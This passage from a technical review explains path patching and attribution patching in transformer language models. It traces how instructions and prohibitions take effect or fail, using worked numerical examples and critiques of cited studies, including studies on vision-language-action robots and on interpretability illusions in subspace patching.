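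This version removes the instruction from one connection, and swapping the two prompts restores the instruction to that connection instead. To measure a sender's direct effect on the output, the experimenter uses the final residual stream at the last position as the receiver.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 prevents heads between the sender and the receiver from relaying the change. Not every method called path patching does this. For example, the formula in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) sets only the sender's activation, so its score for a pair of heads also includes any influence that passes through heads between them.

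Patching the receiver's inputs separately shows whether the sender changes where the receiver attends (through the query or key) or what it copies (through the value). Wang and colleagues focused on the queries of the name-copying heads and found four heads that direct their attention away from the repeated name. They then replaced those four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which either the repeated name or its position differed. The position mattered more, since reversing it lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name lowered it to 1.77. A head that attends to "Answer in French" could likewise send the language itself or only its position in the prompt.

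### Two heads and a bypass

Suppose head A, in layer 12, attends from "is" to "French" and writes a French signal at "is". When this signal reaches the query of head B, in layer 20, B attends to "hot" and copies a vector that favours "froid". Without the signal, B attends to the first token and adds nothing. A's signal also bypasses B by staying in the residual stream. The unembedding matrix turns it into a mild preference for French words, and a feed-forward block in layer 25 strengthens that preference.

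Suppose the logit difference is 4 with the instruction and −4 when "Birds sing loudly." replaces it, for a total effect of 8. Suppose also that the contributions are additive: 3 units go from A through B, 1 goes from A through the feed-forward block, and 1 goes from A directly to the output. Other components carry the remaining 3.

| Replaced with its value from the uninstructed run | Logit difference | Drop |
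|---|---|---|
| A, whole head | −1 | 5 |
| B, whole head | 1 | 3 |
| A and B, whole heads | −1 | 5 |
| A's contribution to B's query | 1 | 3 |
| A's contribution to the output, feed-forward block recomputed | 2 | 2 |
| A's contribution to the output, feed-forward block frozen | 3 | 1 |

Patching one whole head at a time would give scores of 5 for A and 3 for B, but both scores include the same 3 units. A reader who adds them to get 8 counts those units twice, and could wrongly conclude that the heads act separately and that nothing else matters. Patching both heads together would show the overlap, but not whether A changes where B attends or what B copies.

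A's output at "is" can't affect the key or value that B reads at "hot", because "hot" comes earlier. But A also runs at "hot", and if it writes a French signal there, it may change what B copies. An experimenter who patches A at every position at once will therefore mix the two routes.

The last two rows of the table differ only in how they treat the feed-forward block. Wang and colleagues recomputed these blocks, so what they call a direct effect includes anything the blocks do with the sender's output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) does the same. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) treats each block as a component with its own connections, so the experimenters can change what the block in layer 10 sends to the output without changing what layer 11 receives. Recomputing the blocks is enough to find which heads influence which, but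 not to measure how much the blocks themselves contribute. Their contribution may be large, since removing all of them after the first layer left GPT-2 small unable to do the name task.

### Testing a whole set of routes

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths. A model with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output, so the experimenters give each path its own copy:

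$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

They then feed the original prompt to the paths they believe are important and the comparison prompt to all the others. If they have found every path that matters, the output shouldn't change. To score the result, they divide the average size of the remaining change by the average size of the change when every path gets the comparison prompt. The proportion explained is 1 minus this ratio.

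In the French example, keeping the instruction only on the routes through A gives a logit difference of −4 + 5 = 1. This is 3 short of 4, and the largest possible shortfall is 8, so the routes through A explain 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%, of the instruction's effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a standard account of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, in a model with two attention layers. The account says that the head's query and value depend only on the tokens at the relevant positions, and that its key depends on an earlier head that identifies the preceding token. Tested separately, these three claims explained 48.7%, 64.1% and 53.3% of the heads' effect, but together they explained only 28.2%. Also allowing routes from the relevant tokens through any of the eight first-layer heads raised the combined figure to 48.6%, and further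 additions raised it to 73.5%. The account identified the main routes but missed much of the effect, even though induction heads are among the best-understood mechanisms in transformers. A similarly simple account of how a model uses an instruction would need the same test.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the list of paths is complete. If several identical components decide an output by majority vote, any majority of them is enough for a perfect score, and adding the rest wouldn't raise it.

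### Which components carry out a patched request

Variengien and Winsor used path patching to study what happens after request-patching, which makes Pythia-2.8b apply one prompt's request to another prompt's story. To measure the direct effect of each attention head and feed-forward block, they replaced only its direct contribution to the logits with the value from a prompt that asked a different question. In their main comparison, the source prompts asked for the main character's name and the target prompts asked for the season. After request-patching at layer 16, the model gave the character's name an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none.

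Variengien and Winsor compared this with ordinary prompts that combined the target's story with the source's question. On average, the heads' direct effects were 11% lower after the patch than on these natural prompts, and those of the feed-forward blocks were 5% higher. They conclude that the late layers work much as they normally would. The evidence is weaker for individual components, because their formula divides each change by the combined effect of all components. If a head that normally supplies 3% of the total stopped working, the measured change could be only 3%. The lists of top contributors overlapped by 57%, compared with 73% to 83% for repeated measurements on identical prompts, depending on the number of comparison prompts. The patch therefore probably changed which components contributed most.

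Redirecting the heads' attention did not reproduce the effect. When the researchers made every head attend to the story as it did on the natural prompts, the character's name reached a probability of only 0.14. The feed-forward blocks then contributed 26% less than on the natural prompts. Variengien and Winsor speculate that these blocks detect a mismatch between the original question and the word the heads retrieve, but did not test this.

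The study also found that the components responsible for the answer depend on superficial details. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of the components that supplied more than 3% of the total direct effect. When the prompts asked the same question, the overlap was 23% for questions about the city and 56% for questions about the time of day. Some heads contributed only when the city had a particular name, such as L20H3 for "Valencia" and other heads for "Cusco".

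In Pythia-2.8b, the request and the retrieval happen in quite cleanly separated layers, but no fixed set of heads performs the retrieval. If instructions work similarly, head B might select "froid" but play no part in selecting "petit". Averaging over many questions would give B a low score and could hide it altogether, so an experimenter should look at the results for each question first.

### Translation, cues and measured bypasses

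Few studies have applied path patching to explicit instructions. The closest counterpart to the French example is *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), which path-patched each head of Llama 2 7B on translation tasks. Patching changed the logits by more than 1% for only a small share of heads, most of them in layers 12 to 20 or the last two layers. Language pairs with a common source or target language shared more than 60% of these heads, and the two directions of one pair, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese, shared more than 70%.

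A head that serves both translation directions can't be a dedicated "write English" head. It might pass on which language the prompt requests, or it might carry the meaning of the sentence. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates these two functions by using one kind of comparison prompt for the target language and another for the meaning. But it patches whole heads, so it doesn't show how the model combines the two kinds of information.

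*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines cues such as a suggested answer in a multiple-choice question. "Reader" heads attend to the suggested letter, while "writer" heads strongly affect the answer but mostly attend elsewhere, an arrangement rather like A and B. Replacing the outputs of three early readers with their values from a prompt without the cue reversed 17 of the 76 answers that the suggestion had changed. The writers also passed on the effects of heads other than the readers.

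*The Key Handoff* (2026) offers a good design for measuring how much of a patch's effect bypasses a chosen set of heads. It studies how hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layer, look up a value. In Nemotron-H, inserting only the changes in eight selected heads' outputs nearly reproduced the full effect of a patch, and holding those outputs fixed sharply reduced it. In Nemotron-3 Nano, which has a later attention layer, part of the effect bypassed the selected heads. The same two tests would show how much of an instruction's effect does so.

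Sun and colleagues sort the components involved in following an instruction by depth. They treat components before the layer where they measure the instruction's direction as supplying that direction, and those after it as carrying out the instruction. This order is consistent with a route from the earlier components to the later ones, but a later component doesn't necessarily read what the earlier ones wrote. Path patching between the two groups would test whether it does.

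### Counting the paths

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 connections if queries, keys and values are counted separately. Llama-3.1-8B has about half a million such pairs. A complete route through GPT-2 small can pass through one of 12 heads or skip the layer at each of the 12 layers, so there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, possible routes, even before counting token positions and feed-forward blocks.

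Wang and colleagues avoided most of this by working backwards. They first tested which heads affect the output directly, then which heads influence those, and so on. *APP* (2025) instead prunes the model for the task before patching. Exhaustive searches remain slow. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC, which automatically patches connections one by one, took about five hours on an A100 GPU to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large.

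Testing connections one at a time also misses those that matter only in combination. A graph of connections can represent two states that jointly determine a third, since a component with two inputs can compute an AND, though Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue otherwise. But finding such a combination by brute force would mean testing some 400 million pairs of connections in GPT-2 small.

### Replacing the patch with a gradient

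Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects from gradients, for paths as well as for whole components. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a receiver's input $x_r$ shows how sensitive the output is to small changes there. Multiplying it by the change in the sender's output gives an estimate of the path's effect:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_{s \to r} = \big(s(p^+) - s(p^-)\big) \cdot \nabla_{x_r} Y.$$

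One backward pass gives the gradients for every receiver. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), scoring all the connections takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the *Query Circuits* test, this took less than 10 seconds.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the shortcut to models that rate text under different output formats. It scores connections both between and within token positions, and measures the expected rating, $\sum_r r\,P(\text{rating} = r)$. The circuits stayed stable when the experimenters paraphrased the instructions.

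The shortcut can be inaccurate because it treats the rest of the network as linear. Suppose head B divides its attention between "hot" and the first token, and adds $3/(1 + e^{-x})$ to the logit difference, where $x$ is the attention score of "hot" minus that of the first token. Suppose also that $x$ is 6 with A's signal in the query, which puts 99.8% of B's attention on "hot", and −6 without it. Removing the signal therefore lowers the logit difference by 2.99. But small changes in $x$ near 6 barely affect the attention, so a linear estimate made there is much too small.

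| Estimate of the drop | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient at $x = 6$ | 0.09 |
| Gradient with one second-order correction | 0.62 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | 2.97 |
| Actual path patch | 2.99 |

The gradient alone would miss the most important route in the example. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls this problem saturation and describes a common remedy, averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between the two prompts.

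The corrections in the table come from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ the Hessian of the output with respect to it, the largest part of the error is usually $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. They add this term to the estimate and divide its size by that of the original estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\delta \cdot \nabla Y|}.$$

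The gradient is probably adequate when the score is well below 1. In the example the score is about 6, and the estimate of 0.09 is indeed untrustworthy. The correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, so Zhang and Wang recommend using it only on components with high scores. Splitting the change into $K$ steps divides the bound on the remaining error by $K^2$.

They found that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. Earlier corrections had used only the component's own curvature, which was 2 to 66 times smaller than the whole network's and almost uncorrelated with it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82%. Averaging gradients between the two activations would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size.

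These experiments replaced random tokens or swapped names, and none involved an instruction. The main error term grows with the square of $\delta$, so the gradient estimate will probably be less accurate when the comparison deletes a whole instruction than when it changes "French" to "German". The correction also treats each component separately, and covering interactions between components would require a number of corrections that grows with the square of the number of components. An experimenter can still use gradients to shortlist connections for exact patching, as long as the shortlist includes connections with a low estimate and a high reliability score, like the one from A to B.

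## Patching when the instruction is disobeyed

Many of the experiments so far used only prompts on which the model followed the instruction, so they can show how an instruction takes effect but not why it sometimes fails. When a model reads "Answer in French" and still replies "cold", patching can help find out what happened to the instruction's signal. The signal may never have reached the last position, it may have arrived too weak, or it may have arrived at full strength but been outweighed by a preference for the English answer.

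Suppose the instruction brings a signal to the last position that, on most questions, adds 8 to the logit difference between the French and English answers. The table shows three invented questions that the model answers in English despite the instruction, and it assumes that all effects are additive. The last column gives the logit difference after patching in the signal from a prompt on which the model obeyed.

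| The signal is | Without the instruction | With the instruction | With the patched signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| weak | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| overridden | −12 | −4 | −4 |

In the overridden case, the patch changes nothing because the full signal was already there. If the patch also changed nothing in the first case, the later layers would be failing to respond to the signal. A small total effect can also come from two large effects that mostly cancel out. This could well happen with prohibitions, which often name the thing they forbid and might make the model more likely to produce it.

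### Forbidding a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested prohibitions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Each of the 2,500 prompts has one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is". The uninstructed prompt asks for exactly one English word. The instructed prompt adds "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." before the question. Rana measured the probability $P_0$ that the model gives the word without the prohibition, then sampled 16 answers to each instructed prompt.

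| $P_0$ | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

The logistic curve that Rana fitted to the 40,000 answers is

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)}},$$

which rises from 5% at $P_0 = 0$ to 45% at $P_0 = 1$. It fits the averages well but predicts individual prompts poorly, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.165. Even when the model would almost certainly have said the word, it avoided it more than half the time, so the strength of the original preference doesn't explain a failure by itself.

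For the internal measurements, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the answer contained the forbidden word when the model always chose the most probable token. This gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes. Where $P_0$ was at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Where $P_0$ was below 0.2, it lowered the probability by 0.02 in successes but raised it by 0.41 in failures. Rana points out that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because the model is unlikely to choose the word unless its probability is high.

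The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, lowered it by more than 0.1 in 40%, and lowered it by 0.1 or less in the remaining 33%. The small drops in the last group don't show that the signal was absent. For example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 would belong in this group, but it reduces the word's odds from 99:1 to 19:1.

### Attention to the prohibition

Rana measured attention from the last position, averaged over heads and layers, and found almost no difference between failures and successes. For prompts with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes. In both, "do not" received 0.6% and the question received about 21%. These averages don't support the obvious explanation that the model fails because it attends too little to the prohibition.

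The forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern is not evidence that attending to the word causes failure.

These averages could still hide a difference in a few heads. They also cover only the last position, and the prohibition comes before the question's tokens, so their representations could already contain information about it. A general lack of attention at the last position is therefore an unlikely explanation, but attention could still be a cause.

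Rana also calculated how much each layer's attention and feed-forward block add directly to the forbidden word's logit. In the last layer, for prompts with high $P_0$, the feed-forward block added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Without the prohibition, the contributions in the two groups were nearly identical. The feed-forward block accounts for most of the difference, but its output depends on what earlier components computed, so the failure may have started in one of them.

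### Why the end of the curve is fixed

To test causation, Rana patched 250 prompts, 50 from each band of $P_0$, with half failures and half successes overall. Each patch replaced the residual stream at the last position of the instructed run with its value from the uninstructed run, which removed the prohibition's effect from that position. The table gives the change in the forbidden word's probability. These figures come from a corrected version of the study, because the patches in the first version reused a cached state that earlier patches had altered.

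| Patch after layer | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 18–19 | between −0.01 and 0 | between +0.01 and +0.03 |
| 20–23 | between −0.14 and −0.05 | between +0.01 and +0.06 |
| 24–25 | between −0.15 and −0.14 | between +0.02 and +0.07 |
| 26–27 | between −0.14 and −0.11 | between +0.24 and +0.38 |

Rana concludes that the late layers carry the prohibition's effect, in opposite directions for successes and failures. But the last value of each curve follows from the design. Layer 27 is the final layer, and, as in the French and German sweep, patching the last position there must reproduce the source run's output, which here is the uninstructed one:

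$$\Delta P_{27} = P(\text{word} \mid p^-) - P(\text{word} \mid p^+).$$

The value of +0.38 in successes is therefore the prohibition's total effect with the sign reversed, and it would be the same whichever layers produced that effect. The curve must also start at zero, because both prompts end in the same token.

The opposite signs at the end also depend largely on how Rana formed the groups. Suppose the model gives the forbidden word a probability of 0.5 on two prompts, and the prohibition changes this to 0.1 on one and 0.9 on the other. The first prompt counts as a success and the second as a failure, so the final patch must give +0.4 and −0.4.

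The choice of prompts adds to this. About 70% of all failures had a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, where the prohibition lowered the word's probability on average, but only about a fifth of the failures in the patched sample did. Failures with a $P_0$ below 0.2, where the prohibition tends to raise the probability, made up about a fifth of the sample but only a tenth of all failures. The negative curve therefore describes this balanced sample rather than a typical failure.

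The curves begin to leave zero around layers 18 to 20, which suggests that some of the prohibition's effect has reached the last position by then. In failures, the change is almost complete by layer 23, but in successes it is still no more than 0.07 after layer 25, less than a fifth of its final value. Layers 26 and 27 can still read the prohibition's influence from other positions, which is enough to restore most of the suppression. Perhaps whatever promotes the forbidden word reaches the last position several layers before whatever suppresses it.

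Measuring probabilities may exaggerate the delay, though Rana doesn't propose this. If one patch raises the forbidden word's logit from 6 below its only rival's to 3 below, and the final patch makes them equal, the first patch closes half the gap. Yet it raises the word's probability only from 0.2% to 4.7%, while the final patch raises it to 50%. Plotting the logit difference by layer would show whether the delay is real.

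The patching experiments also measure the probability of only the forbidden word's first token, and the word's preferred spelling is a single token in fewer than half of the prompts. Some of the measured probability may therefore belong to other words that start with the same token. For example, in successes with high $P_0$, the first token still had an average probability of 0.22 under the prohibition, while the whole word's was at most 0.10.

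The result of patching a single component is not fixed in advance, because the rest of the residual stream keeps its instructed value. When Rana replaced only one layer's attention output at the last position, the probability changed by at most 0.10. So no single layer's attention at that position carries the whole effect, though layers 26 and 27 could substitute for each other. Patching both together would test this. Rana did not patch the feed-forward blocks, though they showed the larger difference in direct contributions.

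Because the comparison prompt leaves out the whole prohibition, these results also can't separate the effect of forbidding "Paris" from the effect of mentioning it. Separating them would require a comparison prompt with a neutral sentence that mentions "Paris", much as the earlier example used "She teaches French."

### Patching in a clearer version of the constraint

Removing a signal from a failed run doesn't show whether a stronger signal would have worked. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested this with constraints that a prompt leaves unstated. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The car has to be there, even though the short distance suggests walking. Another version of each prompt states the constraint.

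For 100 such scenarios, the researchers copied the state at the last position from the explicit prompt into the implicit one. They patched the layer where a probe best detected whether the constraint applied, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one. In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised this difference from 1.40 to 7.78. On control prompts where the constraint didn't apply, it lowered the difference by only 0.84, which suggests that the patch didn't simply carry over a finished answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch lowered the difference from 0.49 to 0.42, even though the probe was 88% accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the constraint but doesn't use it in its decision.

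The paper's accuracy figures make that conclusion doubtful. Stating the constraint raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, nearly the same gain as for Qwen3-14B. GPT-OSS-20B evidently does use an explicit constraint, but in a way that this patch missed. Later layers might read the constraint from earlier positions, or the model might apply it while writing its reply.

The study also doesn't report the log-probability difference on the explicit prompts, a value that a patch after the final layer would have to reproduce. If that value is also about 0.4 in GPT-OSS-20B, the patch had nothing to restore. Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching several layers might work where patching one failed.

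### Robots that act without an instruction

An instruction can also have little effect because the rest of the input already shows what to do. This happens in vision-language-action models, which produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Many of them combine a vision-language model with a separate network, the action expert, that generates the movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested five vision-language-action models on simulated tasks with the correct instruction and with an empty prompt. The table gives success rates for three sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with the correct instruction first.

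| Model | Different objects | Several goals in one scene | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0%, 31.6% | 92.6%, 5.8% | 91.0%, 55.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100%, 96% | 98%, 12% | 92%, 58% |
| X-VLA | 100%, 60% | 94%, 10% | 98%, 48% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93%, 70% | 97%, 0% | not reported |
| SmolVLA | 89.2%, 0% | not reported | not reported |

The instruction matters most when one scene allows several goals. It matters least for OpenVLA-OFT on the object tasks, where removing it lowers the success rate by only 4 percentage points. Without an instruction, a version of SmolVLA trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, loses only 3 points on that benchmark's easy tasks, whereas the LIBERO version fails every object task. Sensitivity to language therefore depends on the training and the task as well as the architecture.

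A model can succeed with an empty prompt and still use the instruction when it has one. GR00T N1.5 succeeded on 70% of the object tasks without an instruction but on only 50% when the instruction named the wrong object. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" before the task, π0.5 still completed it in 29 of 30 attempts. They take this as evidence that π0.5 doesn't follow the meaning of instructions. The table better supports a narrower explanation, that π0.5 uses the description of the task but ignores the negation.

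Patching shows that the activations that carry an instruction can change what these robots do. The researchers gave π0.5 an empty prompt and replaced all the activations in its vision-language model with those from a run with the correct instruction. Success on the tasks with several goals rose from 6% to 80%, close to the 90% reached with the correct instruction in that test. But the model's architecture largely guarantees this result, because the action expert receives the instruction only through the activations they replaced.

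A smaller intervention, editing the vision-language model's states at the instruction's positions, is more informative. It restored the choice of goal without an instruction in four of the five models, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

The patch also nearly determines the outcome in the study's most prominent result. Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5's action expert with activations from a different task, and the robot followed the other task's movements 99.6% of the time. They interpret this as evidence that the expert stores movements tied to particular coordinates. However, they overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers, numbered 16 and 17, at every position that produces an action. The model then only has to convert the final states into movements, so it would probably reproduce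 the other task's movements regardless of how it normally represents a task.

The same problem affects their test on a physical arm, which reached for an object's recorded position in all 50 trials after they had moved the object. Patches that stop well before the last layer would test their interpretation better.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed individual words in the instructions and patched the attention outputs in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects, and removing the instruction also had a strong effect. Replacing an object's name with the name of something absent from the scene had a much smaller effect. π0.5 was less sensitive overall than GR00T N1.7.

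Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far the predicted movements were from a recorded demonstration of the original task, without running the robot, so a model that correctly followed the reversed direction would score badly. The results show that the words influence the movements, but not that the model obeys them. The signs of the effects are also unclear, so their sizes are safer to interpret. Under the study's definition, a negative value means that the changed instruction made the prediction worse, but in their discussion they interpret negative values in late layers as evidence that it sometimes helped.

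The gradient shortcut worked for GR00T N1.7, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with exact patching, but not for π0.5, where the correlation was only 0.09.

### Instructions to answer incorrectly

An instruction can also conflict with what the model knows. In *How Does an LLM Process Conflicting Information In-Context?*, a short conference abstract, Naranjo Coronel, Demircan and Schulz (2025) gave Llama-3.2-1B one true and one false statement, such as that the capital of France is Paris and that it is Berlin. They then added either "Now I will give the correct answer" or the same sentence with "incorrect", and had the model complete "The capital of France is". The model gave the true or false answer as the added sentence required.

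The researchers copied the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time from the "correct" run into the "incorrect" run. The patches had a strong effect at the changed word in layers 2 to 9 and at the last position in layers 6 to 15. Naranjo Coronel and colleagues suggest that both effects may arise simply because the patch brings back the original run. Patching the whole residual stream would certainly do so at the two ends of the sweep, but this is less certain for a single block's output, because the rest of the residual stream stays unchanged.

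The experiment used only two facts, each with the true and false statements in both orders. The effects were stronger when the false statement came first, but four pairs of prompts are too few to show whether this holds generally. The sentence is also a first-person announcement, not a command. Since the model did what the sentence required in both versions, the experiment can't show what goes wrong when a model told to answer incorrectly answers correctly anyway.

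## What a patching result can and cannot show

In several of the experiments on disobedience, the design largely determined the result of the patch in advance. Even without that problem, a patching score measures only a change in the model's output. Researchers use it to infer that the model stores the instruction at the patched site, that the model uses or doesn't use that site, or that the patch shows how the model normally follows the instruction. These inferences fail in different ways and need different controls.

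### "The model stores the instruction here"

The best evidence that a vector holds an instruction comes from patching it into a run on a new question and finding that the model follows the instruction there. For example, a vector taken from a prompt that asks for answers in French might make the model complete "The opposite of big is" with "petit". Even then, the vector may have held something less than the instruction, such as the topic of France or some trace of the exact wording.

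Patching 100 questions that all use the instruction "Answer in French" can't show whether a site stores the instruction or just the word "French", because the wording never changes. An experimenter can test this by also patching from "Reply as a Parisian would", which asks for roughly the same behaviour in different words, and from "She teaches French", which contains the word without the command. If the site stores the instruction, patches from "Reply as a Parisian would" should produce French answers and patches from "She teaches French" shouldn't. The same comparison would strengthen evidence from probes.

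A successful patch also can't show that the instruction is stored only at that site, because attention may have copied it elsewhere.

### "The model uses it here"

This inference is fairly safe when an experimenter replaces a whole activation and the output changes as the instruction would change it. It is riskier when the experimenter first searches for a part of the activation that works. Many researchers think that models represent features as directions in activation space, so they patch along one direction $v$ of length 1 and leave the rest alone:

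$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to adjust the direction $v$ until the patch has the desired effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, shows that such a search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that returns its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and computes $y = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$:

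$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The output is exactly what the input 5 would give, although $h_3$ is still 1. The difference in $h_1$ set the size of the patch, and the patch changed $h_2$, which is normally inactive.

The same effect can occur in feed-forward blocks. Their hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ must map many directions, its nullspace, to zero. Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the nullspace part of the patched direction $v$ and patching again. If the patch's effect mostly disappears, it depended on variation that later layers never receive.

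*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) tests this on the John and Mary name task in GPT-2 small, patching the last position in layer 8. The results below are from the conference version. A reduction of 100% means that the patch eliminated the preference for the correct name, and a higher value means that the patch reversed that preference.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
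|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One trained direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the trained direction in the feed-forward block reduces the logit difference by almost half, though replacing the whole activation slightly increases it. Removing the direction's nullspace part eliminates most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passes the equivalent test. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward block's weights with random numbers. This is their best evidence, because random weights can't have learned anything about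 names.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". (Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper they criticize.) They regard a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the items right. They also note that a patch could halve the logit difference by moving the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect large for a single component.

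A second experiment fitted a separate direction to each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. These directions changed answers, but Wu and colleagues object that each was tested on the same pair it was fitted to. Such a direction may only make the model return the source run's answer. The conference version acknowledges that the problem seems worst when the search overfits a small dataset.

Wu and colleagues' third objection is that the nullspace test rejects good explanations too. In the small network, the direction $(0,0,1)$ isolates $h_3$, which carries the signal. Its row-space part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and the original test patches the subspace that the row-space part spans. Rescaling the vector to $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$ gives

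$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1, 1.6, 1.8), \qquad y = 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.$$

The good direction therefore passes. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction also passes, because its row-space part points the same way. The test can't tell the two directions apart, so Wu and colleagues' broader point holds for this example. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinctions in this network artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the directions' roles. In a real transformer, an equivalent rotation would have to mix separate components.

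Most experiments on instructions patch whole activations and don't search for a direction. The problem matters more for fitted directions, such as the "truth" direction that Thavarasa and Sukumar used. A fitted direction should work on new questions and new wordings, and fitting one on a network with random weights shows how large an effect the search alone can produce. An effect much larger than that of patching the whole activation is also a warning sign.

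### From finding a site to controlling behaviour

Research on facts suggests that the place where patching finds something stored is not necessarily the place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that editing a feed-forward block's weights can change a fact whether or not the fact appears to be stored there.

The small network suggests why, and Makelov and colleagues prove the connection. Let $h$ be a block's hidden activation at the token that names the subject, and $c$ the distance that a patch moves it along $v$. The patch adds $c\,W_{\text{out}}v$ to the block's output. A permanent edit can add the same vector:

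$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a b^\top, \qquad a = c\,W_{\text{out}}v, \qquad b^\top h = 1.$$

At that token, $W'_{\text{out}}h = W_{\text{out}}h + a$, the same as after the patch. The edit also applies to every other token, so the experimenter chooses $b$ to have little effect on them. In tests, the edits and the patches had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. So a direction that the model doesn't normally use can be enough for a successful edit.

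These results concern facts, but the algebra applies to any patch along a single direction in a feed-forward block. An edit that makes a model answer in French wouldn't show that the edited layer stores such instructions. A patching map also doesn't show which layer is best to edit, so the experimenter has to try the edit and check its effect on unrelated prompts.

### "The model doesn't use it here"

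If patching out a component's activation from the run with the instruction has no effect, the model can manage without that activation, but it may still use it when it isn't patched out. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer compensated. This self-repair appeared even in models trained without dropout.

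Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds 2 more than usual when A's output is missing. Removing A then lowers the logit difference by only 1. If the experimenter instead removes only A's direct contribution to the output and freezes everything else, the logit difference drops by 3. The difference between the two drops, 2, is the amount by which B compensates for A.

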